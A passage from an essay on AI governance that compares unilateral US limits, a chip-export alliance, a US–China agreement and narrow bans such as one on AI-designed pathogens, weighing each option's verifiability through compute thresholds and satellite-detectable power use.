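The best argument for the United States acting alone is that it can start at once. It has most of the largest data centres and only a handful of companies to supervise, and it doesn't need anyone's agreement to prevent accidents at home. Koonin makes the best argument against a strict limit, which is that slowing only Western developers would let less accountable governments take the lead in AI. Like other arguments based on rivalry, this one is much stronger against a long halt than against inspections or security rules.

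An alliance would have more control over the supply of chips. Belfield proposed an international AI agency to set and monitor standards, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement". Only countries that met the standards could import the most advanced chips. Few countries can make such chips, so most would have a strong reason to join. Belfield also suggested that the United States and its allies might eventually carry out frontier training together, under heavy security. Koonin mentions a different coalition plan, from Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues, that would focus on assessing threats and preparing defences.

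A chip alliance gives the countries outside it a reason to build their own supply, as China is already doing. Its members would also have to trust Washington not to cut them off, which became harder after the June order against Anthropic. Belfield concedes that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge concentrations of chips. If better methods or distributed training changed that, the alliance would lose much of its power.

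An agreement with China would address the rivalry directly and cover most of the places where large training runs could happen. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the two countries have about 80 of the world's 111 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Baker and colleagues argue that a shared danger can lead even rivals to cooperate, if each can check that the other is complying.

The main objection concerns that condition, which is harder to meet under a stricter limit. Two governments could plausibly monitor each other's runs above 10²⁷ operations, because each would need an enormous site. Under a cap of 10²⁴, either side could cheat with a few hundred chips. *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* describes how quickly trust might fail if a shipment of chips disappeared in the United States and China had to decide whether the Americans had really lost it. The essay proposes dismantling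 the supply chain for AI chips. One reader replied that a pause would push development towards rogue actors and secret projects, whereas safety testing would keep it with companies that everyone can see.

The narrow bans that Koonin prefers, such as one on using AI to design pathogens, would probably attract wider support, since hardly anyone would lose much by giving up that use. But they would be harder to verify than a limit on the largest training runs. A state could break the pathogen ban with an existing model and a small number of chips, whereas a run of 10²⁷ operations would need a power supply that the other side could find by satellite.
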